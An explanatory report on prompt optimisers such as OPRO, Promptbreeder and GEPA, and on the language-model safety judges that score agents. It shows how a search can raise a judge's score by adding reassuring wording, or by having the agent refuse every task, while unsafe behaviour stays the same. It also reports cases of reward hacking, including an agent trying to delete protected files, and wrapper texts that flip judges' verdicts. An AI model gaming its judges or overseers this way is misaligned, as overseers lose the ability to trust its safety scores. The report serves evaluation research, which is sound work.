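# Automated prompt optimisers and the language-model judges that score agent safety

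## How prompt optimisers work and where the safety judge comes in

A large language model's behaviour depends partly on its weights, the numbers set during training, and partly on the text it receives. For a chatbot or an agent, that text begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Small changes to the prompt's wording can change results considerably, and people are poor at predicting which changes will help. Since about 2022, researchers have therefore built programs called prompt optimisers, which propose new versions of a model's instructions, score them and keep the best, without changing the weights.

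In most of this work the score has been accuracy on questions with known answers. Safety has no answer key, because whether an agent behaved safely depends on what it did, in what circumstances and with whose permission. People need a long time to read hundreds of runs, so developers often have a second language model, a safety judge, read them and return a verdict or a score. The optimiser then maximises the judge score, the number computed from those verdicts.

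In a hypothetical example, a developer writes 60 risky tasks for an office assistant, a language model with access to a mailbox, a shared drive and a payment tool. In one task, an email in the inbox contains instructions to forward the payroll file to an outside address. In another, the user asks the assistant to clean up old files, and the folder holds the only copy of a contract. The assistant works through all 60 tasks under its current system prompt, and the judge reads the record of each run and returns 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. If 33 runs pass, the optimiser receives that score, perhaps with the judge's comments, and writes a new system prompt, called a candidate prompt. The assistant then repeats the tasks under the candidate prompt, and the optimiser keeps it if the score goes up.

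After hundreds of rounds, 57 runs pass. Either the assistant now behaves more safely, or the new prompt has changed how its runs read to the judge. The judge score cannot distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires an independent measure of real behaviour that the optimiser did not optimise, such as a mail server log that shows whether the payroll file was sent. The system prompt is only one part of the harness, which is everything around the model that shapes the agent's behaviour, including retrieved skills, tools, filters and control code. An optimiser with access to more of the harness has more ways to change the score.

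The papers that introduced the three optimisers below tested them on other objectives rather than in this loop, nearly always with an answer key. They therefore provide evidence about how the searches work, but little direct evidence about safety judges. One task, on privacy, comes close to this loop.

### OPRO: past prompts and their scores

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which repeatedly prompts a language model to write a new instruction with as high a score as possible. Each prompt includes three example problems and the 20 best instructions found so far, listed from worst to best with their scores rounded to whole numbers. The model responds to the prompt eight times per step. A program then tries each new instruction on a fixed set of training problems, counts the correct answers, and adds the instruction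 and its score to the history. By default, OPRO runs for 200 steps and generates up to 1,600 instructions.

Yang and colleagues call the model that solves the problems the "scorer LLM", a confusing name here because that model doesn't do the scoring. Its answers are scored against known answers, without a judge.

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", with which Google's PaLM 2-L model reached 80.2% accuracy. The familiar "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8%. A search over wording can change a score substantially while hardly changing the meaning of the instructions. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that prompt with the familiar one, scored 49.4%.

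### Promptbreeder: a population that evolves

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) describes a program based on evolutionary algorithms. The program keeps a population of 50 units. Each unit holds two task prompts, applied one after the other, and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt". The program draws two units, compares their accuracy on a random batch of 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. A run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

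Mutation is itself a call to a language model. If P is a task prompt and M a mutation prompt, the new task prompt is

P′ = LLM(M + P),

where the plus sign joins two pieces of text. The mutation prompts evolve as well, under a further instruction H:

M′ = LLM(H + M).

The program also searches over methods of generating new prompts. Each time, it picks one of nine mutation operators at random. Some ignore the parent prompt and write a new one from the problem description, some show the model a list of prompts drawn from the whole population, and one works backwards from a correct solution to an instruction that might have produced it.

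The best zero-shot result on GSM8K, 83.9%, came from a prompt that was little more than the word "SOLUTION". A person would be unlikely to write that on purpose, but the search could find it because it selects prompts only by whether they raise the score, with no explanation of why they work.

### GEPA: reading the failures

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, put more information into each step. Their optimiser, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, runs a candidate prompt on a handful of items and hands the full traces (reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs) to a reflector, the language model that reads failures and feedback and writes the next candidate prompt. In outline:

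```
divide the items into a feedback set and a selection set
pool = [starting prompt]; score it on every selection item

while rollouts remain:
    parent = PICK(pool)
    batch  = 3 items from the feedback set
    run parent on batch; keep traces, scores and written feedback
    child  = reflector(parent, traces, scores, feedback)
    run child on the same batch
    if child's average beats parent's:
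        add child to pool; score it on every selection item

return the prompt with the best average on the selection set

PICK(pool):
    for each selection item, find the prompts with the top score on it
    drop any prompt that another one dominates
    draw one of the rest, weighted by how many items it leads
```

A rollout is one run of the system together with its scoring. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. The surviving prompts form a Pareto front, in which each prompt is best or joint best on some item, even if its average score is mediocre. If the system contains several prompts, GEPA takes turns rewriting them, one per round.

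The Pareto front keeps the search from getting stuck. With Alibaba's Qwen3 8B model on four tasks, a version that always rewrote the current best prompt gained 6.05 points over the starting prompts, while the version with the Pareto front gained 12.44. When the score measures safety, a side effect is that a prompt that wins on only one odd item, where the judge may have erred, can stay in the pool and be rewritten into new prompts.

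Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. Qwen3 8B's average score across six tasks was 45.23 before optimisation, 48.91 after GRPO with 24,000 rollouts per task, and 54.85 after GEPA. GRPO beat GEPA on one task, the AIME-2025 mathematics competition, by 38 to 32. The headline claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" fits one task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Complete GEPA runs used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, about 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO, and these counts exclude calls to the reflector. The GEPA runs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in all, so a small team can afford to send thousands of queries to a judge.

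A side experiment reversed GEPA's reward, so that it looked for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. One prompt it found scattered trivia about honey and sleeping dolphins among the formatting rules, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting rule instead of an answer. The loop worked as well for a harmful objective as for a useful one, and the prompt it found relied on an interaction between phrases that a person would have struggled to foresee.

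### Dev items and held-out items

Any search that keeps the best of many attempts will keep some that scored well by chance. The usual protection is to divide the test items into a dev split, which the search uses to accept or reject candidate prompts, and a held-out split, which no step of the search uses. In GEPA, the feedback set supplies failures for the reflector and the first test of each child prompt, while the selection set is used to choose the final prompt. Both sets influence the search, so this report counts both as part of the dev split, even though machine-learning papers call one training data and the other validation data.

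By default, OPRO did not use a separate set of examples to select prompts. Yang and colleagues tested adding one and decided it was unnecessary because scores on unseen examples rose and fell with training scores. However, their final training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy.

On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise output constraints, a GEPA variant that merges prompts from different lineages lowered Qwen3 8B's score on held-out items from 36.90 to 28.23. The algorithm returns the prompt in its pool that scores best on the dev items. The starting prompt was in the pool throughout, so the returned prompt must have scored at least as well on those items. The held-out items contained kinds of constraint that the dev items lacked.

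Scoring prompts on a selection set costs money, so there is pressure to do it less. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) observe that GEPA's original loop scores every accepted child prompt on the whole selection set before continuing. In their alternative, a child can become a parent as soon as it beats its own parent on a small batch, and only 20 of 100 candidates are scored on the full set. They report gains of up to 11.22 points over the starting prompt on tasks with known answers. If a safety judge supplied the scores, the optimiser could build a whole line of prompts on a few verdicts about a few items.

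A held-out split protects against choosing a prompt that scored well by chance on the items used to optimise it, but not against a judge that makes the same mistake on every item, because the same judge also scores the held-out runs.

### What a score reveals and what a comment reveals

The three optimisers differ in how much information about the scoring reaches the model that writes new prompts.

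| Optimiser | What the prompt-writing model receives | Tasks in the original paper | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | The 20 best instructions with rounded scores, plus three solved examples | Grade-school maths; 23 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard | Known answers |
| Promptbreeder | Usually one parent prompt; for some operators a list or a ranking, without the scores | Arithmetic, commonsense questions, instruction induction, hate-speech classification | Known answers or labels |
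| GEPA | Traces, scores and written feedback on three items | Two maths sets, multi-step question answering, evidence retrieval, output constraints, privacy | Known answers or checkable constraints, except for privacy |

A whole-number score between 0 and 100 can take 101 values, so it carries less than seven bits of information. Eight scores per step, as in OPRO, carry at most 54 bits. The prompt-writing model cannot infer from so little information that a judge gives higher scores for, say, a request for confirmation before any deletion. It can only write more prompts like the ones that scored higher.

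It is not certain that showing a model the prompts' numeric scores helps it write better ones. OPRO found worse prompts when Yang and colleagues hid the scores and showed only the order. But in early trials by Fernando and colleagues, the model failed to interpret the numbers and copied prompts from the list, so they withheld the scores. In one operator, they also listed prompts from worst to best while telling the model that the order was the reverse, because this gave more varied results. Both teams used models from 2023, and current ones may well handle such numbers better.

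Optimisers can also use written feedback. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) reprints OPRO-style instructions next to those of PE2, another optimiser. The OPRO-style instructions list old prompts and their scores, while PE2's show wrong answers beside the correct ones and include a request to explain why the prompt led to the errors. GEPA extends this to any text the scoring process can produce, such as compiler errors or the rubric items that a response failed. On IFBench, the feedback lists the constraints that the response met and those it missed.

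A safety judge in that position might write of the payroll task, "Unsafe. The assistant did not tell the user about the suspicious instruction before acting." This comment discloses a line of the rubric. GEPA always instructs its reflector to pick out all "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task and put it into the new prompt, so the rubric line will probably end up there. Developers often want this, just as new staff should know the rules they will be assessed on. But "Always tell the user about suspicious instructions" can produce an assistant that holds back the file, or one that mentions the danger and forwards the file anyway, and a judge that checks for the mention will pass both.

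Written feedback speeds up the search less than GEPA's overall results suggest. Agrawal and colleagues gave the same feedback functions to two rival optimisers, TextGrad and Trace, which averaged 59.14 and 56.30 over the six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and worked examples by their scores, reached 58.67, and GEPA reached 65.22. Written feedback alone did not put an optimiser clearly ahead of one that relied on scores, so much of GEPA's lead must come from the rest of its design. Yang and colleagues similarly found that adding error cases to OPRO's request left the results about the same.

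An optimiser can still exploit a judge that returns only a number. The lack of other feedback makes its search slower and less directed, but it can select prompts that score well without understanding why they do, as "SOLUTION" showed.

### The parts of a safety judge

A safety judge consists of a model, a rubric, a view of the agent's behaviour, and a rule that turns the model's output into a verdict.

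The judge model can be a general chat model with a prompt that describes the job, or a guard model, which is usually smaller and trained on examples labelled safe and unsafe. A chat model is easy to adapt, since the developer can add a rule such as "never forward payroll data" to the rubric, and it can provide the explanations that a reflector needs. A guard model typically returns a label, sometimes with a category of harm or a probability, and what it classifies as harmful depends largely on its training data. Its output gives an optimiser less text to learn from, though a probability is still more informative than a yes or no.

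Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, describe a prompted judge in enough detail to show the parts at work. Their subject is privacy. A small model on the user's own machine, which the user trusts, may ask a stronger commercial model for help but should not pass on personal details. The test set, PUPA, consists of 901 real user queries that contain names, employers and the like. For each query there is a list of private items p₁ to pₙ, and the judge answers one narrow question per item: does the outgoing request q′ contain it? The leakage score is the share of yes answers:

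Leak(q′) = (number of items the judge finds in q′) / n.

If a query has three private items and the request gives away one, leakage is one third. Under a second rubric, the judge assesses whether the final answer is at least as good as the one a commercial model originally gave. The judge compares the two answers twice, once in each order, because judge models can favour an answer for its position. If the judge gives the same reply both times, its preference has followed position, and the program records a tie. A reply that begins with "yes" counts as 1.

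PAPILLON also used a prompt optimiser, MIPROv2, and the number it maximised was

(quality − leakage + well-formedness) / 2,

where well-formedness is a third model-judged check, on whether the request is a proper prompt. A sum like this hides trades. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, optimisation raised quality from 71.8 to 85.5 and cut leakage from 17.4 to 7.5, as intended. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, quality rose from 41.2 to 58.0 while leakage *rose* from 27.8 to 39.3. Quality minus leakage still improved by 5.3 points. The judge need not have made a single mistake for this to happen. The formula allowed the system to buy quality with privacy.

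### Judging a reply and judging a record of actions

The evidence a judge sees matters as much as its rubric. When the concern is a harmful reply, such as instructions for making a weapon, the reply is the behaviour being judged, so a judge that reads all of it has all the evidence it needs. When the concern is an agent's actions, such as deleting files or sending messages, the judge reads a record of them, which may be long, shortened or incomplete. The record usually contains tool calls, tool outputs and the agent's own remarks. It therefore mixes lines from the software around the agent, such as one showing a delete command, with lines from the agent itself, such as an assurance to the user that nothing was lost. The system prompt can change how many of these assurances appear. A judge that sees only the final message has to rely on the agent's account.

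PUPA's leakage check falls between the two. The outgoing request is text, but sending it is an action that discloses any private details it contains. The judge compares the request with a fixed list, so the system's apparent good intentions are unlikely to affect the score. This is considerably easier than reading forty tool calls and deciding whether the agent had permission to make the thirty-first.

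### GEPA's privacy score

PUPA was one of GEPA's six tasks. Agrawal and colleagues reused the dataset and the two-prompt PAPILLON system, and their score again combines sub-scores for answer quality and leakage. They do not name the model that produces these sub-scores when describing the set-up, but Li and colleagues define both as verdicts of a prompted judge, so GEPA was very probably optimising a model judge's score. The reflector's feedback text contained only the two sub-scores.

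On 221 held-out queries from the task nearest to safety, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 78.57 to 94.47 and Qwen3 8B's from 80.82 to 91.85. MIPROv2, which searches on scores, was restricted to instructions without worked examples. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's score to 91.85, within three points of GEPA's result.

The evolved prompts look sensible. They tell the model to replace names with roles, make dates and places less specific, and keep the purpose of the query. In the series that the paper prints, every revision of the starting prompt also asks for a paragraph explaining how the model protected privacy. This paragraph would not improve the score on PAPILLON's leakage check, which covers only the outgoing request, but it might improve the score from a judge that read the model's whole output.

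All of these figures are judge scores, and the paper reports no independent measure alongside them. The human checks on the judge come from Li and colleagues' earlier work and cover 50 examples for each rubric. People agreed with the judge 70.8% of the time when it had rated the small model's answer worse, and 65.4% of the time, counting ties as agreement, when it had rated the answer at least as good. On leakage, the majority agreed with the judge in 86% of cases, but participants saw the judge's score before saying whether they accepted it, which tends to inflate agreement. Most of the disagreements were false alarms. None of these checks involved text from a GEPA prompt, so they don't show whether the judge stayed as accurate after a search had used about 2,400 rollouts to raise its score.

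A plain text search would be an easy partial check to add, and it needs no judge. It could look in the outgoing requests for the private items that PUPA lists for every query. It would miss paraphrases and any private items left off the list, which Li and colleagues drew up with the help of a language model and had not yet verified by hand.

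## How a safety score can rise while behaviour stays the same

The score alone could not show why the office assistant went from 33 passes to 57. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) provides definitions that make the question precise. The paper is theoretical, with no new experiments on language models, and it covers automatic evaluators in general, not only safety judges.

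Let x be a task, y the agent's run on it, and π the agent's policy, meaning the probability of each possible run. A new system prompt produces a new π. Let R(x, y) be the true quality of a run and R̂(x, y) the judge's score for it. Then, averaging over tasks and runs,

J(π) = average of R(x, y)

Ĵ(π) = average of R̂(x, y)

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

Ĵ is the judge score and g is the score gap. Nobody can observe J directly, so an independent measure must be used in its place. Wahi warns against treating any such measure as the truth, since experts and tests also make mistakes. Calculating g also requires both scores to be on the same scale, such as the percentage of runs that ended safely.

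A constant gap does no harm. If a judge adds five points to every run, it still ranks all prompts correctly. The trouble starts when the gap grows during the search, so Wahi also reports g(π) − g(π₀), where π₀ is the policy under the starting prompt. An optimiser never sees Ĵ itself, only an average over the finite dev split, which differs from Ĵ by some sampling error ε. A rise in the measured score therefore has three parts:

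rise in measured score = rise in J + rise in g + rise in ε.

Only a rise in J is an improvement. A rise in ε means the prompt happened to be tested on items that favoured it. The gap g can rise because the judge makes more mistakes, which is a judge exploit, or because its verdicts are correct but leave out something that matters.

### A judge exploit in numbers

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and 20 end unsafely. The judge catches 95% of the unsafe runs and never flags a safe one, so it reports 19. The optimiser tries two new prompts. Prompt A adds a rule that cuts the unsafe runs to 18. Prompt B tells the agent to end with a paragraph about the safeguards it considered, but changes none of its actions. This paragraph makes the judge miss a fifth of the unsafe runs it would otherwise have caught.

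| Prompt | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs reported | Judge score | Independent measure | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 19.0 | 81.0 | 80 | 1.0 |
| A | 18 | 17.1 | 82.9 | 82 | 0.9 |
| B | 20 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 80 | 4.8 |

The numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such sets of tasks. The optimiser picks B, which raises the judge score by 3.8 points, but the whole increase is in the score gap. The optimiser has also rejected the only prompt that made the agent safer.

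A more accurate judge might not stop an optimiser from choosing a prompt that hides unsafe behaviour over one that reduces it. If there are u unsafe runs and the judge catches a share c of them, the reported count is u × c. Suppose prompt A cuts u by a tenth, while prompt B leaves u unchanged but cuts c by a fifth by changing the wording of the runs. The optimiser prefers B whatever the starting value of c, even 100%, because B lowers the reported count more. The choice depends on how far the catch rate falls when the wording changes, which a flip rate measures as the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that change (here, 20%). Testing the judge on ordinary runs won't reveal this, because they rarely contain the wording that the optimiser will find.

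The optimiser could also combine the two prompts. The combined prompt would produce 18 unsafe runs, of which the judge would report 13.7. The score would rise by 5.3 points, and 2 of those points would come from safer behaviour. This would be harder to spot than prompt B alone because the independent measure would also improve.

Another paper by Wahi, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), describes a production search that found a prompt like prompt B. The new prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's vocabulary, while precision at the actual task stayed the same.

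### Luck in choosing among many prompts

Now suppose the judge is perfect. The optimiser writes 50 prompts, each with a true unsafe rate of 10%, and scores each one on its own 100 independent tasks. The number of unsafe runs per prompt will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. A given prompt has a 2.4% chance of producing four or fewer unsafe runs, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the 50 will. On average, the best-scoring prompt will have a measured unsafe rate of about 4%, and a developer who looks only at that prompt will believe that the search has more than halved the unsafe rate.

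Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rule of thumb for the apparent gain of the best of k equally good candidates on n items:

apparent gain ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation of the score differences on single items. If σ is instead the spread of single scores around the known true rate, the formula gives 8.4 points for the 50 prompts, against an exact answer of about 6, so it exaggerates when k is modest. It does show that four times as many items halve the effect, and that testing more prompts increases it slowly.

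Giummarra and colleagues also ran GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a skill document and keeps only edits that raise its score on a selection set. They scored answers by fixed rules, without a judge, and simulated how large a gain luck alone would produce. For SkillOpt with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model on competition mathematics, the best of 20 useless candidates gained a median of 6.2 points in simulation. SkillOpt's actual gain was 6.0 points on the selection set and only 0.4 on held-out items. GEPA gained 6.0 points on the same dataset with fewer candidates and more items. This was above the 95th percentile of its simulation (4.9), and most of the gain remained on held-out items. Even a large gain doesn't prove that an edit helped. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised a word-overlap score by 15.6 points on its selection set for a question-answering task but lowered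 the held-out score by 3.2.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same effect in GEPA using 600 held-out items, which again had known answers. When GEPA had only 16 items for choosing prompts, its own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on classifying questions, but the real gain was 19.2. On sorting bank customers' queries, its scores showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the gain in GEPA's scores was always within 3 points of the real gain.

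In separate loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, most rewrites after the first made performance worse, which gives more reason to doubt any accepted rewrite. Hu and Tang calculate that a candidate truly worse than the current prompt by one standard error will still pass a keep-if-better test about one time in six. When it passes, its measured gain overstates the true change by 1.53 standard errors on average.

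These results are direct evidence about prompt optimisers, though not about safety judges. They also support the easy remedy of testing the winning prompt on fresh items. In the example with 50 equal prompts, the winner's expected unsafe rate on 100 new tasks is 10% again, because it did better on the old tasks only by chance. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and current prompts on 64 unused items removed the average overstatement, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

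Testing on new tasks does not correct the score for prompt B, because the prompt's wording is present in every task. On 100 new tasks of the same kind, 20 runs will end unsafely and the same judge will again report 15.2. A developer who repeats the test may become more confident in a prompt that has not changed the agent's behaviour.

### Real changes that the score values wrongly

A third prompt, C, tells the agent to refuse every task. The judge correctly rates all 100 runs as safe, which matches the mail server log. The score gap is therefore zero when only safety is measured, even though the assistant is useless because it completes no tasks.

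This is over-refusal, and all of the judge's verdicts are correct. Wahi counts both incorrect assessments and omitted requirements as errors in the score, because R stands for everything the developer wanted, including finished work. By that definition, prompt C has a very large gap. The gap a developer sees depends on what the independent measure covers. A log of harmful events will support the judge's score for prompt C, and so would a better judge with the same rubric. The developer needs a second set of harmless tasks that the agent has to complete, or a usefulness score that the optimiser can't sacrifice to raise the safety score. PAPILLON's combined formula had the same kind of fault, because it let a small model gain quality while losing privacy.

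Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, report a milder version of this problem. They tested ways to make agents safer in a simulated environment with tools, without a prompt optimiser. One method, a jailbreak defence in which the model examines its own output, cut GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.22% to 6.99%. The defence would look like a success from the safety figure alone, but GPT-4's helpfulness score also fell from 7.57 to 4.17.

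### From reward models to in-context reward hacking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, and tracked the scores from both reward models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

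They tested reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed

score = d(α − βd), with d = √D.

D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the outputs have moved from the starting model's. α sets the early gain and β the later damage. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β the optimised model is worse than the original. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. If the small model's errors had been random noise, the true score would have kept rising, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores became unreliable.

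In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also account for the amount of preference data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log N, D), where N is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and D is the distance from the starting model. Once D exceeds log N, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. By this formula, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons. Neither formula can be used to calculate the gain for a safety judge that consists of a chat model and a rubric, because such a judge has no comparable N and a prompt search doesn't control D.

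In 2024 two groups found similar failures in models whose weights had not changed, and called these failures in-context reward hacking. Alexander Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite tweets for engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In another test, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. These tests belong with prompt C because their objectives left out toxicity and file protection.

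*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a case closer to prompt B, because the judge and the human raters used the same rubric. One model played both author and judge for 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge gave scores and comments and the author rewrote the essay. Three people then rated each version without seeing the others. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which the human scores also rose steadily.

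A second copy of the same judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier rounds, gave scores that stayed close to the human ratings. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. The shared conversation therefore seems to have caused much of the error. The effect was weaker in GPT-4. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment involved rewriting essays rather than prompts and didn't select the best of several attempts, but it is still a practical reason to keep the judge from seeing the optimiser's history.

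Wan and colleagues followed this work with LCO (LLM-based Constraint Optimization). They define in-context reward hacking as a run that ends with higher helpfulness and lower safety than it began with. Under LCO, the model writes three to five safety constraints for the task. It then generates several candidate outputs, combines and alters them, and selects one for safety and effectiveness. With GPT-4, the share of tweet-rewriting runs in which toxicity grew fell from 76.00% to 36.73%. Unsafe behaviour in the tool tasks fell from 22.22% to 6.99%, although the paper reports 0.69% for the full method in its tests of separate components. On tweets, a simpler prompt that puts safety ahead of the task did better than LCO with two of the four models.

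In the tool tasks, GPT-4o rated the candidates for safety during the search, and GPT-4 then judged how often the final behaviour was unsafe. LCO searches for outputs that a model rates as safe, so judge exploits could account for part of the improvement. Wan and colleagues report 92.5% agreement between GPT-4o and human evaluation. This is reassuring about typical outputs, but prompt B would beat prompt A even if the judge were perfect at the start.

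### Changing weights, selecting outputs and rewriting prompts

Wahi compares three ways of optimising against a score. Training changes the model's weights and produces a new checkpoint that people can't easily interpret. Selection doesn't change the model. It draws several outputs and returns the one the judge scores highest. It can return only what the model already produces, though with more samples it will find rarer errors in the judge. Prompt optimisation produces a text that shapes every later output.

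Training, output selection and prompt optimisation can all exploit the same fault in a judge. If the judge overrates long explanations, training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the wordy outputs, and prompt optimisation adds instructions to give more detail. The three can also build on each other. For example, a prompt can make a misleading phrase more common, selection can then favour outputs that contain it, and training on those outputs can make the model's use of it permanent.

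It would be useful to know how much a judge's error can grow as behaviour changes. Wahi gives a bound that applies to all three methods. Suppose the judge's error on a single run, R̂ − R, always lies in a range of width W. Then

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ W × √(D / 2),

where D is again the KL divergence, averaged over tasks. The proof takes two steps. When the probabilities of the runs change, the average error can change by at most W times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of runs. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(D/2).

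The bound is correct but often too loose to use. If a judge's only mistake is to pass some unsafe runs, its error is 0 or 1 and W = 1. To guarantee that the gap grows by no more than 5 points, D must stay below 0.005. Choosing the best of four outputs can raise D to 0.64, at which the bound allows a rise of 56 points. The problem is worse for prompts, because limiting the number of words or edits doesn't limit D. One added line can change behaviour far more than a page of additions. Developers who use a model through a company's servers often can't measure D.

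A method with a larger KL divergence (D) is not necessarily more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. In Wahi's counterexample, a system has three equally likely outputs. All have a true score of 0, but the judge wrongly gives the second a 1, so its average error is 0.33. One method can change the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, which gives a D of 0.280 and lowers the average error to 0.15. Another can change them to 33%, 40% and 27%, which gives a D of only 0.013 but raises the error to 0.40. The error depends on how likely the wrongly scored output becomes. Gao and colleagues reached a related conclusion from experiments in which reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. They advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

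If method X can produce every policy that method Y can, then X's worst possible gap is at least as large as Y's. Wahi points out that we can't assume weights and prompts are related this way in general. Even when they are, the comparison concerns only the worst policy each method can produce, and a search through the larger space may never find it.

### Whether prompt search is safer

There are two arguments for thinking prompt search safer than training: people can read the result, and a prompt changes the model less.

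Prompts have the advantage of being readable. A reviewer can compare two versions, find a copied test answer or an unexpected instruction to use a tool, and restore the old version in minutes. Checkpoints can't be reviewed this way. But the reviewer reads only the instructions, while the exploit depends on how the judge responds to the output they produce. Prompt B's request for a paragraph about safeguards looks like good practice, and the privacy prompts that GEPA evolved contained a very similar request. The effect of the trivia in GEPA's harmful mathematics prompt was equally hard to foresee, although the trivia was easy to read.

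Wahi tests the idea that prompting changes a model's outputs less than selection does, using a small calculation with five invented outputs. A restricted search stands in for prompting and can shift probabilities only in a fixed way and by a limited amount, while selection can draw up to 4,096 samples. True quality starts at 0.31. When the judge overrates two rare, poor outputs, the limit protects quality, which rises to 0.60 under the restricted search but falls towards 0.10 under selection. When the judge overrates the most common output, which is also the worst, the restricted search lowers quality to 0.04. A small change is therefore enough to do harm if the judge overrates something the model already does often. This may well apply to safety judges, since assistants already write plenty of reassuring remarks and a prompt only has to elicit more of them.

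Some evidence does favour optimising prompts rather than weights. Wahi cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes than methods that did not change the model's weights. A less capable search will miss some exploits, but it may also miss real improvements, and prompt optimisers are getting better. Limits on each edit help less than they seem to, because many small edits can add up to a large one. A misleading phrase also has a wider effect in a shared system prompt than in a single conversation, because it affects every run until someone removes it.

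## Wording that changes a judge's verdict

In the worked example, prompt B won because its paragraph about safeguards made the judge miss a fifth of the unsafe runs it would otherwise have caught. That figure was invented, but several research groups have measured how wording affects real judges. They change the wording of a model's output, keep its substance fixed, and compare a judge's verdicts before and after.

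In nearly every test, people (or a language model following their instructions) wrote the misleading text and gave it directly to the judge. None of these groups ran a prompt optimiser, so the results show what an optimiser could find and how much it could gain, but not whether it would find it.

### The same reply with different text around it

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the most tightly controlled test in *Style Over Substance*. They took 300 replies in which a chatbot complied and 300 in which it refused from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of attempts to make chatbots answer harmful requests. They added a fixed text, called a wrapper, before or after each reply. Six wrappers make a harmful reply sound safe, and three make a refusal sound dangerous. A program checked that the reply inside each wrapper matched the original byte for byte.

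Each judge assessed the same replies with and without the wrapper. Some replies are harder to judge than others, so if the wrapped and unwrapped replies had been different, that could have explained a difference in verdicts. The main measure is the flip rate, here the share of a judge's correct verdicts on unwrapped replies that become wrong when the wrapper is added.

Judges also change their verdicts when nothing else has changed. Developers usually try to prevent this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, but that isn't always enough. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the general quality, not the safety, of the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. Its verdict on a pair changed between runs 6.4% of the time on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore had most judges score each original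 reply three times. A judge's noise floor is the share of replies on which its three verdicts differed, and a flip rate counts as evidence only if it is clearly above that floor.

Seven of the eight judges used language models, and the eighth was a keyword rule included as a baseline. Two of the seven were guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The other five were chat models with a rubric, including GPT-4o-mini twice, with different rubrics. The table gives flip rates (in per cent) on harmful replies for three of the wrappers.

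| Judge | Token refusal | University course | Ethical reflection | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, generic rubric | 19.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

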